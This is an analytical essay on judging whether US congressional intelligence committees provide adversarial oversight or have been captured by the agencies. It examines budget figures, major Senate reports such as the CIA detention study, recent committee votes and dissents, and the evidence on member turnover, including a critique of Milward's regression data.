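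Congress has repeatedly declined to change who controls the intelligence budget. After the September 11 attacks, the Senate voted 73 to 24 against giving the intelligence committees power over appropriations. Of the Appropriations Committee members who voted, only Mike DeWine supported the proposal, and he would have kept a share of the power because he also sat on the intelligence committee. In 2004 the Senate created an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, but Zegart reported in 2011 that it had never met. In 2007 the House set up a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members that could only make recommendations, and dropped it after four years.

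Zegart wants to combine the authorization and appropriations powers in one committee, because an agency has little reason to respond to a committee that can't credibly threaten its budget. She is probably right about the incentive, but an agency that won over the combined committee wouldn't need to persuade anyone else.

### Growth and cuts

Few people can see the individual lines of the intelligence budget, so outsiders tend to discuss its overall size. *IC Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), divides the budget into two parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for the work of the intelligence agencies, and the smaller Military Intelligence Program supports tactical military operations. The total rose from $63.5 billion in fiscal 2007 to $80.1 billion in 2010, fell to $66.8 billion in 2015, and reached $106.3 billion in 2024.

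Budget growth is a poor indicator of capture. Intelligence budgets rose until about 2010, fell until about 2015 and then rose again, and wars, inflation and limits on federal spending explain these swings much better than capture does. Growth can also result from good oversight of a program that works. Some increases go against an agency's wishes. For example, a committee might double the budget of an inspector general who investigates the agency, or insist on a program that the agency's director would rather drop.

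Cuts are just as hard to interpret. In fiscal 2013 Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the national program. Sequestration, a set of automatic cuts across the government, then removed $3.7 billion, or 7 percent, without any committee having to find fault with an intelligence program. A committee may also cut a program that its agency is glad to lose, such as an old satellite that costs a lot to keep running. When the president is from the other party, a cut may have more to do with the president than with the agency. Appropriators can also restore the money later in a supplemental bill, so a researcher who looks only at the original vote will count a punishment that was later reversed.

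Comparing appropriations with requests avoids some of these problems. In the 14 fiscal years from 2012 to 2025, Congress gave the national program less than the president had requested nine times and more five times, counting the automatic cut in 2013. The difference was never more than 7 percent. The largest run of above-request appropriations came in fiscal 2022 through 2024, when Congress provided a total of $12.1 billion more than requested.

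The two columns may not cover the same things, so those three years aren't clear evidence that Congress acted as the agencies' advocate. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) notes that the appropriated figure for fiscal 2025 includes supplemental funding. If the earlier figures do too, Congress may have appropriated some of the extra money in response to later requests that the table leaves out. Prices were also rising quickly in 2022. Even a genuine increase wouldn't show what the intelligence committees wanted, because the table has no column for the amounts they authorized.

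### Totals without lines

The missing column is in the classified schedule of authorizations, which has the force of law but is closed to the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee sends the schedule to the president and the appropriations committees, and other senators can read it under the committee's rules. They must read it in a secure room, usually without help from their own staff, few of whom have clearance. One intelligence staff member estimated to Zegart that fewer than half of members came in to read classified material.

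The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* explains that the government publishes only two budget totals, one for the national program and one for the military program, and no separate totals for the 18 agencies. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the CIA's budget rose while the National Security Agency's fell, or how funding for a particular satellite changed. The executive branch refused for decades to release even the totals. The director of national intelligence began publishing the national program's request in 2011 because the much-weakened 2010 authorization act required it.

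Changes to the rest of the defense budget are much easier to interpret because the details are published. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $25 million less than the president's total request of $1.07 trillion, which is almost no change. Yet the committee added about $92 billion to the discretionary request for munitions, drones, ships and other items. This is partly because the administration had requested nearly $69 billion as one-time mandatory spending, which the committee moved into the regular annual budget. Researchers can debate which comparison is fairer because the committee published its figures and reasons.

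Outsiders cannot have that argument about the Military Intelligence Program's fiscal 2026 budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the request as $33.6 billion, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the appropriation as $30.9 billion, 8 percent less. These totals do not show whether Congress canceled a failing program, trimmed every program slightly, or funded some of the work through another bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* then asked for $50.0 billion, about 60 percent more than the 2026 appropriation, and said that every other figure in the program would remain classified.

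## Critical reports, public dissent and committee votes

A critical report reveals much more about what an intelligence committee thinks of a program than budget totals, which reveal very little. In a report, the committee has to name the fault and give its evidence. But committees publish few such reports and choose their own subjects, so an observer should ask what a committee risked by publishing one.

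### Why an unwelcome finding is strong evidence

Most oversight activity, such as a briefing or an annual authorization act, does little harm to an agency. But no agency wants voters to read that it misled Congress or supplied bad intelligence before a war. An agency facing such a report can withhold documents, dispute the findings and insist that most of the text stay secret. A committee that publishes the report anyway risks losing future access, and a captured committee has little reason to take that risk. A neglectful committee is unlikely to do the work that such a report requires.

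Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of adversarial committees and 3 percent of captured ones publish a report over an agency's objections in a given Congress. An observer who started at even odds and then saw such a report would be about 91 percent confident that the committee is adversarial. In the earlier example, which did not take the agency's objections into account, a critical report justified only 75 percent confidence.

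Partisan committees also publish damaging reports when the other party holds the White House, which makes such reports weaker evidence that a committee is adversarial. If 25 percent of partisan committees do so, and the observer began by thinking adversarial, captured and partisan committees equally likely, the probability that the committee is adversarial falls to about 52 percent. There is about a 43 percent chance that it is partisan and a 5 percent chance that it is captured.

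### Coding a report

A researcher could code each report by answering four questions from the public record:

- Who began the inquiry? The committee may have acted on its own, after a press report, or because the Senate or the president asked. The coder should also record which party ran the committee and which held the White House.
- Did the agency resist? Withholding documents, disputing the findings or trying to keep them secret all count. Deleting the names of spies doesn't.
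- Does the report name failures? It should identify an agency and a decision. A recommendation that the agencies "improve coordination" isn't enough.
- Did anything follow? Examples are a new law, a canceled program or a dismissal that someone can plausibly trace to the report.

Adding the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because they measure different things. Resistance is the best evidence against capture, while the parties involved help in assessing partisanship. Resistance is also the hardest to code, because a "no" often means only that no dispute became public.

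### Three Senate reports

#### Iraq, 2004

The Senate Intelligence Committee began examining prewar intelligence on Iraq in June 2003, three months after the invasion, when troops had found none of the expected weapons. Its 511-page report, *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), was partly edited for security reasons, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

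The committee focused on an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which was meant to give the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. Kerr (2004) recounts in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main claims about Iraqi weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed "group think" among analysts, according to the Associated Press' *Senate report*. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, told reporters that the assessments had been unreasonable as well as wrong.

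The committee approved the report unanimously, under a president of the chairman's own party, as one might expect from adversarial oversight. Yet Corey cites two British scholars, Anthony Glees and Philip Davies, who called it a "bipartisan partisan document". It was an election year, and both parties could agree to blame the agencies because each wanted to protect its presidential candidate from blame for the decision to go to war.

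The committee postponed the harder question of whether the Bush administration had misrepresented what the agencies told it, and finished that work only in June 2008, after Democrats had taken over the Senate. Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the committee found some of the administration's inaccurate statements had no basis in the agencies' judgments. *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* (Aftergood, 2008) quotes a stronger statement by John D. Rockefeller IV, by then the chairman, that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated or even nonexistent.

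The 2004 report is therefore good evidence that the agencies hadn't captured the committee, but it gives little evidence that the committee would challenge the president. Deference to the White House explains the report better than capture by the agencies does.

Its effects are also hard to identify. Congress reorganized the agencies later in 2004, but it based the law mainly on the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The Senate's Republican leader gave the job to a different committee, even though Roberts had already announced his own reform plans.

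#### CIA detention and interrogation, 2014

In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee's Democratic vice chairman asked for an inquiry into how the intelligence agencies had treated detainees. The chairman, Pat Roberts, refused, and the Democrats couldn't order one themselves. The committee took up the subject after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. In March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

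By then Democrats controlled the committee and the White House. The Republican staff soon withdrew because the Justice Department had reopened its own investigation and CIA officers were unlikely to agree to interviews. The Democratic staff relied on CIA documents instead of interviews.

The committee approved the study in December 2012, and its Republicans filed their dissent two months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Look Back at Congressional Oversight of Intelligence, 2011-2012*. The study's three volumes total 6,252 pages (Aftergood, 2015, *Intelligence Oversight in the 113th Congress*). One covers the program's history, another covers the detention of 119 people, and the third compares the intelligence the program produced with the CIA's claims about it to Congress, the Justice Department and the press.

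John Brennan, President Obama's nominee to run the CIA, told senators in February 2013 that much of the study's summary was "very concerning and disturbing". After he took over, the agency admitted some mistakes but disputed many findings, especially the finding that harsh interrogation had produced no unique intelligence.

The CIA had made the committee's staff work in a building it controlled, on computers it supplied, with a drive set aside for the committee. The dispute escalated in March 2014, when Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate that CIA personnel had searched that drive. They wanted to know how her staff had obtained an internal agency review, which she said supported some of the committee's findings. A CIA lawyer had also asked the Justice Department to consider whether her staff had broken the law.

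Brennan at first dismissed the accusation that the CIA had spied on the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side, and a review board later recommended against disciplining the five. The committee published a redacted summary of the study that December, but the full study stayed classified.

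The agency's search of the committee's files is better evidence of an adversarial relationship than anything the committee said about itself, because an agency doesn't search the files of overseers it regards as partners. Feinstein had also defended the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records in 2013, so she was not a habitual critic of the intelligence agencies.

Partisanship explains only part of this. Democrats were criticizing a program from the Bush years, which gave them a political motive, and Slick notes that the committee split by party over the facts and the lessons. But the Democrats also fought a CIA director appointed by a Democratic president over publication.

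In 2015 Congress limited interrogators across the government to the techniques in the Army's field manual, a rule that Bush had vetoed for the CIA in 2008. Obama had already imposed this limit by executive order, so the law changed little at first, but it made the limit harder for a later president to remove.

#### Russian interference, 2019 to 2020

On August 18, 2020, the Senate Intelligence Committee published the last of the five volumes of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2020). Republicans ran the inquiry, which began in January 2017, under a Republican president whose own campaign was among its subjects. The committee adopted the final volume by 14 votes to 1. The acting chairman's statement, *Rubio Statement on Senate Intel Release of Volume 5* (2020), describes the work as bipartisan in its title, although Republicans and Democrats attached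 separate views that disagreed about what the volume showed about the campaign's dealings with Russia.

The inquiry was a hard test of the committee's independence from party, and the committee did well. It tested the committee's independence from the agencies much less, because most of the findings were about Russia and the Trump campaign. One volume upheld the agencies' judgment that Russia had interfered to help Trump. The committee did fault the FBI, among other things for giving too much credence to a dossier of unverified claims about Trump, but the agencies had reason to welcome much of the rest.

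| Question | Iraq, 2004 | CIA detention, 2014 | Russia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it? | The committee, after troops found no weapons | The committee, after a press report | The committee, after the agencies described the interference |
| Did an agency resist? | No long public fight | Yes, for years | No long public fight |
| Does it name agency failures? | Throughout | Throughout | Some, mainly the FBI's |
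| Did anything follow? | A reorganization based mainly on another inquiry | A law on interrogation | Little that is easy to trace to it |
| How did members vote? | Unanimously | Mostly by party | 14 to 1 on the last volume |

Of the three, the CIA study is the strongest evidence against capture, and it has the least support from the minority party.

### The two-year activity reports

The Senate committee has also published a general report on its own work every two years since 1977. These activity reports almost inevitably score badly on the code, because the committee writes them by custom and they contain little for the agencies to resist.

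The most recent is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024. The committee describes its oversight of covert action, counterterrorism and counterintelligence as "vigorous" and reports at least 16 formal hearings and briefings on Russia. Of the 25 headings under "Oversight Activities", seven are foreign countries or regions. Learning about Russia helps senators evaluate the agencies' work but is not itself an evaluation of that work.

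Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, found no critical self-examination in the committee's report for 2013 and 2014. The committee didn't consider whether weak oversight had contributed to the agencies' errors and excesses, even though those years included Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. He did find useful facts in the report, including that auditors had been unable to validate the financial statements of the CIA, the National Security Agency and a third agency.

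The committee has also narrowed what it promises the public. In 1999 its leaders wrote that the public should get as much information as possible about intelligence activities. By 2013, as FAS points out, the committee promised only information about its own oversight activities. The 2025 report uses much the same wording.

A bland activity report is almost worthless as evidence of capture. FAS called the Senate Intelligence Committee's report for 2011 and 2012 a "skim milk" account, with no sign of conflict between the committee and the agencies. Yet in those years the committee completed and approved its study of CIA detention, which began the worst public fight in its history.

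Some criticism of the agencies is much less prominent than the three big reports. In December 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee's audit team reported on the CIA's medical care for people with "anomalous health incidents", often called Havana syndrome. In its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the committee told the CIA to write clear rules on who qualifies for care, make a plan for providing it, and report its progress within 90 days of the bill's enactment. This criticism was specific and came with a deadline, but it got far less attention than a hearing on worldwide threats.

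### The Levin Center's tests

Carl Levin, a Democratic senator known for his investigations, and Elise Bean, his former staff director, also doubted that counting hearings, reports or bills was a good way to judge oversight. They thought counting might encourage many weak inquiries over a few good ones. *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness*, which they wrote for the Levin Center at Wayne State University's law school, proposed four tests of an investigation.

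The criteria for quality are whether the investigators chose an important subject, used suitable tools, let the people they were investigating respond, and supported their findings with evidence, and whether members agreed on the key facts. Signs of bipartisanship include joint document requests, joint interviews and a joint report. Credibility depends on how others treated the findings, including the president, the agencies, experts and the press. The criteria for policy effect are changes in law, spending, staff or practice, and members' efforts to bring them about.

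These tests were meant for all congressional investigations, and two of them work badly for detecting capture. The CIA study fails the bipartisanship test because the Republican staff withdrew and most of the Republicans rejected the findings. The Iraq report passes it, partly because blaming the agencies suited both parties. Levin and Bean have good reasons to value bipartisanship, which brings in a wider range of questions and makes a report harder to dismiss as politics. But if an agency can persuade one party's members to defend it, a rule that rewards agreement gives those members a veto.

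Credibility has a similar problem, since an agency may accept a report because the evidence is overwhelming or because the report is mild. The CIA's objections to the detention study would lower the study's credibility score, although they make it stronger evidence of the committee's independence.

Policy effects are more useful, but Levin and Bean admit that nobody knows how long to wait for them. A coder who stopped in December 2014 would have missed the interrogation law. Levin and Bean also point out that a complete measure would include investigations that Congress should have carried out but didn't. A refusal to investigate can be found only if someone on the committee asked for an inquiry, as the vice chairman did before Roberts refused in 2004.

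### Unanimous and divided votes

A unanimous vote can mean that members of both parties studied the evidence and reached the same conclusion. This was the early committees' ideal. But members will also vote together if they all depend on the same agency for information and admire its work.

A divided vote is just as ambiguous. It may show that some members found a problem and refused to drop it, or that the parties were fighting about the president. The subject of the vote is more informative than the tally. Unanimous approval is strong evidence against capture if the agency opposed what the committee approved, but it may mean very little if the agency wanted it. A split that crosses party lines is hard to attribute to party conflict.

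Corey tried to measure whether division on the Senate committee was growing. He first used a standard scale that ranks senators from liberal to conservative by their voting records, and counted those beyond 0.5 in either direction as strongly partisan. Their share of the committee began rising in the 1993–1994 Congress and reached a third in 2009–2010.

Corey then examined how committee members voted on the Senate floor on 14 national security measures from 1978 to 2011. For each measure, he calculated the difference between the two parties' yes votes. If a committee has eight members from one party and seven from the other, a unanimous vote gives a difference of one and a perfect party-line vote a difference of eight. The differences became larger and more erratic after 2004. They exceeded three votes on a 2007 homeland security bill and on the 2006 and 2009 laws on military trials for terrorism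 suspects. Corey calls the overall increase in partisanship modest.

That seems about right, but the data are weak evidence about oversight. Corey chose the 14 measures himself, and they include a nuclear arms treaty and a resolution on troops in Bosnia. The 2009 law was one part of a large defense bill, so senators may have been voting on other parts of it. He also didn't compare committee members with other senators. The whole Senate was becoming more polarized, so the committee might have shown the same trend even if it was more bipartisan than the rest of the Senate. Above all, floor votes don't show what members did in committee, where they deal with secret programs.

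According to Corey, one advantage of partisanship is that it makes capture less likely. It is indeed hard for an agency to win over a minority party that stands to gain from exposing it. But a minority can't issue subpoenas or win votes on its own, so the agency may only need to win over the majority.

### Committee votes in 2025 and 2026

The committee publishes its recorded votes on the annual authorization bill, which are more direct evidence of its oversight. The same 17 senators voted in July 2025 and May 2026: nine Republicans, seven Democrats and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

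| Vote | Yes–no | How members split |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2025** | | |
| Make agency heads justify taking money from an inspector general who objects | 8–9 | By party |
| Change the classified annex (contents secret) | 5–12 | Republicans and three from the Democratic side against |
| Approve the bill | 15–2 | Two Democrats against |
| **May 2026** | | |
| Add whistleblower protections | 8–9 | By party |
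| Bar contractors from collecting and selling certain location data | 8–9 | By party |
| Uphold the chairman's refusal to consider two annex amendments | 9–8 | By party |
| Approve the bill | 14–3 | Three Democrats against |

Members split exactly along party lines on several amendments just before the final votes, so counting only the final votes would make the committee look much more united than it was. Final votes are also a poor guide because the bill has 68 provisions, and a senator who hates one may still vote for the bill to pass the others.

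The 2025 vote on the classified annex may be the most interesting of the seven, because it dealt with secret activities and didn't follow party lines. King and two Democrats, Michael Bennet and Mark Kelly, joined the Republicans in voting against Senator Ron Wyden's amendment. They may have known something that made it a bad idea, or they may have trusted the agency too much. Outsiders can't tell which, because the text is secret.

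In 2025, all nine Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee supported a bill that barred companies that sell location data on intelligence facilities from being intelligence contractors. Ten months later, all nine voted against Wyden's amendment to restore the provision. The same president was in office, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the difference. The agencies or the White House may have objected in the meantime, or the Republicans may have disliked the wording, but the committee printed no explanation.

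### Minority views and letters

Members who disagree can attach statements to the committee's report on the bill. These statements are valuable because few other insiders can speak publicly. In 2013 the committee stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from telling a reporter on the record how it worked, according to FAS's *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*.

Wyden has used these statements to reveal problems that would not be visible in a count. In 2025 he wrote that the agencies were abusing "Gang of 8" briefings, which include only the party leaders in Congress and the heads of the two intelligence committees. He said this practice and the limits on what staff could see were the worst in 20 years. He also objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation of the CIA's general counsel.

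Wyden's 2026 statement was harsher. Five days before the committee met, he had submitted two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they were late, and the majority upheld the ruling. Wyden wrote that in more than 25 years on the committee he couldn't remember it refusing to consider an amendment to the annex. He and Martin Heinrich added that the annex supported the activities they were worried about.

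Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the same bill for its "meaningful oversight" in an announcement of the committee's vote. Wyden called it "a dramatic retreat for congressional oversight" in *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). The two senators belong to the same party and had access to the same annex, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the committee was doing its job.

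Wyden's record makes simple partisanship an unlikely explanation. He opposed a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, passed under Obama, because he thought it did too little to protect Americans' personal data. In 2025 he was the only member recorded against Warner's amendment to extend it. His complaint about the blocked amendments is specific, and the recorded vote confirms that they were blocked, although his frequent dissent may mean that he is just hard to please.

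In the majority's statement, Cotton and four other Republicans wrote in 2026 that the bill would correct abuses by the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office under President Biden, including analysis of domestic terrorism with no foreign connection. The bill would impose real limits on the office, but they directed their criticism at the previous administration. They also said that a separate limit, which would keep the National Counterterrorism Center out of purely domestic work, wasn't meant to restrict its support for President Trump's campaign against drug cartels.

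Some dissent defends an agency instead of challenging it. In April 2026 Senator Mark Warner spoke in the Senate against what his office's *On Senate Floor, Warner Sounds Alarm on Political Purge of FBI* (2026) describes as a political purge. He may well have been right, but his target was the president, and many FBI employees would have agreed with him. In July he announced that he would oppose Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Mark Warner says he will vote against Trump pick Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Warner started out optimistic but was disappointed by Clayton's testimony. That suggests he was responding to evidence, although he risked little by voting no, since he expected the Republican Senate to confirm Clayton anyway.

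Letters from the minority are even easier for an agency to ignore. In 2017 the Justice Department advised the White House that agencies didn't have to cooperate with oversight requests from individual members or from a committee's senior minority member, because subpoenas were unlikely to follow. Levin and Bean note that Charles Grassley, a Republican committee chairman, protested to Trump that every member needs accurate information to do the job.

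Wyden got a letter with more support in April 2026, when the Senate was debating the renewal of a foreign surveillance program. In congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the majority leader explains that the intelligence committee's chairman and vice chairman had agreed to a letter reflecting what Wyden wanted, and that the Senate could now take more time to negotiate. Wyden confirmed the arrangement. He probably succeeded because the leaders needed his cooperation to move quickly, which gave him more leverage than he had in committee, where he kept losing by one vote.

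## Member turnover, experience and staff

Ron Wyden could call the blocked amendments unusual because he had spent more than 25 years on the Senate committee and knew what was normal. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also knew their subject well, but used that knowledge to expand the program they oversaw. The two cases support opposite predictions about long service.

The expertise prediction is that long service should make a committee more adversarial, because members who stay longer learn more about the agencies, ask better questions and notice evasive answers. Zegart holds this view, and a congressional staff member told her that "most of what we do in oversight is through the asking of questions". The 9/11 Commission seems to have agreed, since it recommended ending the Senate committee's eight-year limit on service, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select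 Committee on Intelligence* (2004) notes.

The loyalty prediction is that long service leads to capture, because members who spend years with agency officials come to like them, share their outlook, and share responsibility for programs the members approved long ago. The senators who wrote the limit feared this outcome.

Both predictions could be right. Knowledge probably grows fastest in a member's first few years, while loyalty may build more slowly. In that case, a committee would do best when most of its members had served for a moderate time, and a researcher who tested only for a steady rise or fall with length of service might find no relationship.

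It's unclear which kind of overseer the agencies prefer. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, told Zegart that "term limits are stupid" and that the committees were hurting themselves by keeping them. He may have wanted overseers who understood the work, but an agency might also like dealing with people it has known for years.

### How long members stay

Members of Congress rarely arrive knowing much about intelligence. Of the 535 who served in 2009 and 2010, only two had worked for an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, a third or more of the members have typically served in the military. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought learning the basics usually took half of a senator's eight years on the committee.

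Zegart compared how many members of each committee served for ten years or longer between 1975 and 2008.

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |

The gap is large, but Zegart's ten-year threshold exaggerates it. Both intelligence committees limited most members to eight years for nearly the whole period, so hardly anyone could reach ten without an exception. The figures therefore mostly reflect the term limit and provide little evidence of how long members wanted to stay.

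Milward counts 68 departures from the Senate Intelligence Committee between 1979 and 2004, of which the term limit caused 33. The other 35 senators lost an election, moved to another committee or left for some other reason. Members had served an average of four and a half years, compared with seven years and eight months on the Foreign Relations Committee, which had no limit.

Turnover in the House has sometimes been higher still. In the 1993–94 Congress, 11 of the House intelligence committee's 19 members were new. Zegart found that most of its members had served four years or less and nobody had served more than twelve, while one member of House Armed Services had served for thirty. The House still limits most members to serving on the intelligence committee in four Congresses out of any six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee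 Assignment Procedures* (2025).

Zegart found that the share of Senate intelligence committee members who were chamber leaders fell by more than half between 1987 and 2007. She counts party leaders, heads of standing committees and everyone on the Appropriations Committee as leaders, so the figure measures influence more than experience. Some of the fall may therefore mean that fewer members of Appropriations, which controls spending, also sat on the intelligence committee. That would weaken the committee in a budget fight, but it wouldn't show whether the committee was adversarial or captured, since a powerful senator can protect an agency as easily as punish it.

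### Milward's regression

Milward tested the expertise prediction on the Senate committee. She measured instability by turnover, the share of members who were new in each Congress. She expected a stable membership to produce more oversight, but the committee held more hearings when turnover was higher.

She used regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of data. Her line was:

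*open hearings in a year = 0.555 + 0.103 × turnover in percent*

The fitted line predicts about half a hearing a year with no new members, 3.3 at the average turnover of 27 percent, and 5.7 at 50 percent. Turnover accounted for 36 percent of the variation in the number of hearings from year to year (R-squared = 0.36). She calculated that a relationship this strong would appear only about once in a thousand times if turnover and hearings were unrelated.

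Milward found no such relationship between turnover and the number of bills or reports. When she added members' average experience and whether there was a crisis to the regression, the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in hearings. The estimated effect of turnover rose slightly, to 0.129. Crisis years had about 2.6 fewer hearings than other years, and experience had no measurable effect.

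The estimated effect of experience was close to zero, but its margin of error ran from 1.2 fewer hearings a year to 1.3 more for each additional year of average experience. That range is wide for a committee that averaged 3.3 open hearings a year, so experience could still have made a difference even though the effect wasn't measurable. Experience is also hard to separate from turnover, because every new member lowers the average.

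#### Checking the numbers

The table gives Milward's figures for each Congress.

| Congress | Members who left | Turnover as published | Average experience | Open hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | 2 | 15.4% | 3.7 years | 2 |
| 1981–82 | 4 | 26.6% | 4.5 years | 4 |
| 1983–84 | 1 | 6.7% | 6.4 years | 3 |
| 1985–86 | 10 | 6.7% | 3.3 years | 1 |
| 1987–88 | 3 | 20.0% | 4.5 years | 5 |
| 1989–90 | 4 | 26.7% | 4.7 years | 5 |
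| 1991–92 | 3 | 20.0% | 5.3 years | 8 |
| 1993–94 | 9 | 52.9% | 3.8 years | 11 |
| 1995–96 | 11 | 64.7% | 2.8 years | 22 |
| 1997–98 | 6 | 31.6% | 4.1 years | 11 |
| 1999–2000 | 1 | 0% | 5.7 years | 7 |
| 2001–02 | 8 | 47.0% | 4.8 years | 6 |
| 2003–04 | 6 | 35.3% | 4.2 years | 2 |

Milward's regression has 26 observations, one for each year from 1979 to 2004. But turnover changes only when a new Congress begins, so she has only 13 turnover values and uses each twice. This makes the result look more certain than it is. Going by the published figures, a relationship this strong would still arise by chance less than once in a hundred times with one observation per Congress.

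She also misstates the size of the effect. She writes that a 10-point rise in turnover brings one more hearing in a two-year Congress, but the coefficient of 0.103 matches her table only if the extra hearing is per year, or about two per Congress. She also says she compared hearings with turnover in the previous Congress, but the published line uses turnover in the same Congress.

The entry for 1985–86 is a much bigger problem. Ten members left a committee of 15, yet the published turnover is 6.7 percent. In nearly every other Congress, Milward's turnover figure equals departures divided by committee size, which here would be 66.7 percent. She seems to have misplaced a decimal point. Her figures on experience support this. The average fell from 6.4 years to 3.3, but if 14 of the 15 members had stayed, it would have risen.

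The slip matters because the committee held only one open hearing in that Congress. Replacing 6.7 percent with 66.7 cuts the coefficient by about half, to 0.05, and lowers the R-squared from 0.36 to about 0.12. The relationship is then too weak to rule out chance by the usual standards.

The remaining relationship depends on one Congress, 1995–96, when 11 members were new and the committee held 22 open hearings. With the slip corrected and that Congress left out, the line is almost flat.

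Other factors could explain why the committee was so busy in 1995–96. Republicans had just taken control of the Senate, which changed the committee's membership and gave it a Republican majority under a Democratic president. McGrath found that committees in general hold more hearings when the other party has the White House. The committee was also looking into the CIA's ties to a military officer in Guatemala, and a national commission was reviewing the role of the intelligence agencies. The election may therefore have brought in the newcomers and also led to many of the hearings.

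The finding about crises is no more reliable. Milward lists a crisis in eight of the 13 Congresses, but the summary statistics for her regression imply only five, so the regression must have used different data. Congresses with a crisis on the list averaged 8.25 open hearings, compared with 4.2 for the others. Some entries on the list are also questionable. The crisis for 1995–96 is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow but wasn't arrested until 2001.

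#### Public hearings only

Any regression on these data would cover only open hearings. Milward gives the number of closed hearings for two Congresses. From 2001–02 to 2003–04, turnover fell from 47 to 35 percent and open hearings fell from six to two, but closed hearings rose from 73 to 108. The committee therefore held about 40 percent more hearings in total as its membership settled, although the open hearings alone would suggest it had become less active.

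Two Congresses prove nothing about turnover, and the invasion of Iraq probably explains much of the increase.

Milward concluded that ending the eight-year limit, as the Senate had just done, would not increase oversight and that lower turnover would mean fewer hearings. Her corrected data support neither that prediction nor the expertise prediction. Later figures are no clearer, since the Lugar Center's total of 91 for 2019 and 2020 lies between Milward's totals of 79 and 110 for the last two Congresses under the limit, and the two sources may have counted differently.

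### Why newcomers might hold more hearings

A better study might still find that new members make a committee more active, and Milward suggests several possible reasons. New senators may enjoy what Johnson calls the committee's "James Bond aura" and lose interest once the routine sets in. They may also call hearings because they have a lot to learn. Or, she speculates, they may start out independent and become co-opted after a few years of intensive CIA lobbying.

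Only the last of these explanations is capture, but all of them predict that a committee full of newcomers will hold more hearings. Researchers therefore can't distinguish them by counting hearings, even accurately. They would need to track how each member's behavior changes over time.

| If newcomers are active because of | Attendance over the years | Questions over the years | Efforts to protect the agency |
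|---|---|---|---|
| Early enthusiasm | Falls | Fewer of every kind | No change |
| A need to learn | Falls a little | Basic questions give way to harder ones | No change |
| Independence that later gives way to capture | Holds steady | Become gentler | Increase |

A senator who used to ask how a satellite works and now asks why it failed its last test has learned about the program. One who still attends every meeting and fights for the satellite's budget, but has stopped asking about failures, looks captured. These patterns would be easiest to see in transcripts of closed sessions, together with attendance records and members' requests to the agencies. Public hearings would be a poor substitute because the committee holds so few that most members would have only a handful of questions to compare.

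#### Who leaves, and why

Following the same members over time also shows whether their views change, which a single comparison of new and long-serving members cannot show. If senators who admire the CIA enjoyed the committee and stayed, while skeptics got frustrated and left, the long-serving members would be friendlier to the agency than the newcomers even if nobody had changed their mind. That would still be bad for oversight, but rotating members faster might not fix it if party leaders kept appointing admirers.

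Departures forced by the eight-year limit are useful evidence about turnover because senators did not choose who left. Four of the 13 Congresses Milward covers followed at least five such departures. Those four averaged five open hearings, compared with 6.7 for all 13. In 1985–86, when the limit accounted for nine of the ten departures, the committee held only one open hearing. This is far too little evidence to show that newcomers reduce oversight, but it counts against the idea that forcing members out makes a committee more active.

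The Senate dropped its term limit in 2005 while the House kept its own, so as another test, researchers could compare how each committee's behavior changed after that date. But the Senate made other changes at the same time, such as giving its committee a new oversight subcommittee, so any difference might have more than one cause.

Party leaders can also remove a member without appearing to. In January 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson declined to reappoint Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chairman of the House committee. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Turner then had to leave the committee because the House limit exempts the chairman and he had used up his time as an ordinary member. In a turnover count, his departure would look like any other expired term, even if a leader had removed him for questioning the agencies too much or too little.

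### Staff

Experienced staff can make up for inexperienced members, since they remember what an agency promised five years ago. Zegart found that the Senate intelligence committee's full-time staff shrank from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee grew by 59 percent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, couldn't fill the gap. In 2008 about a thousand of its employees held top secret clearances, but only 73 had the additional clearance needed for the most sensitive intelligence.

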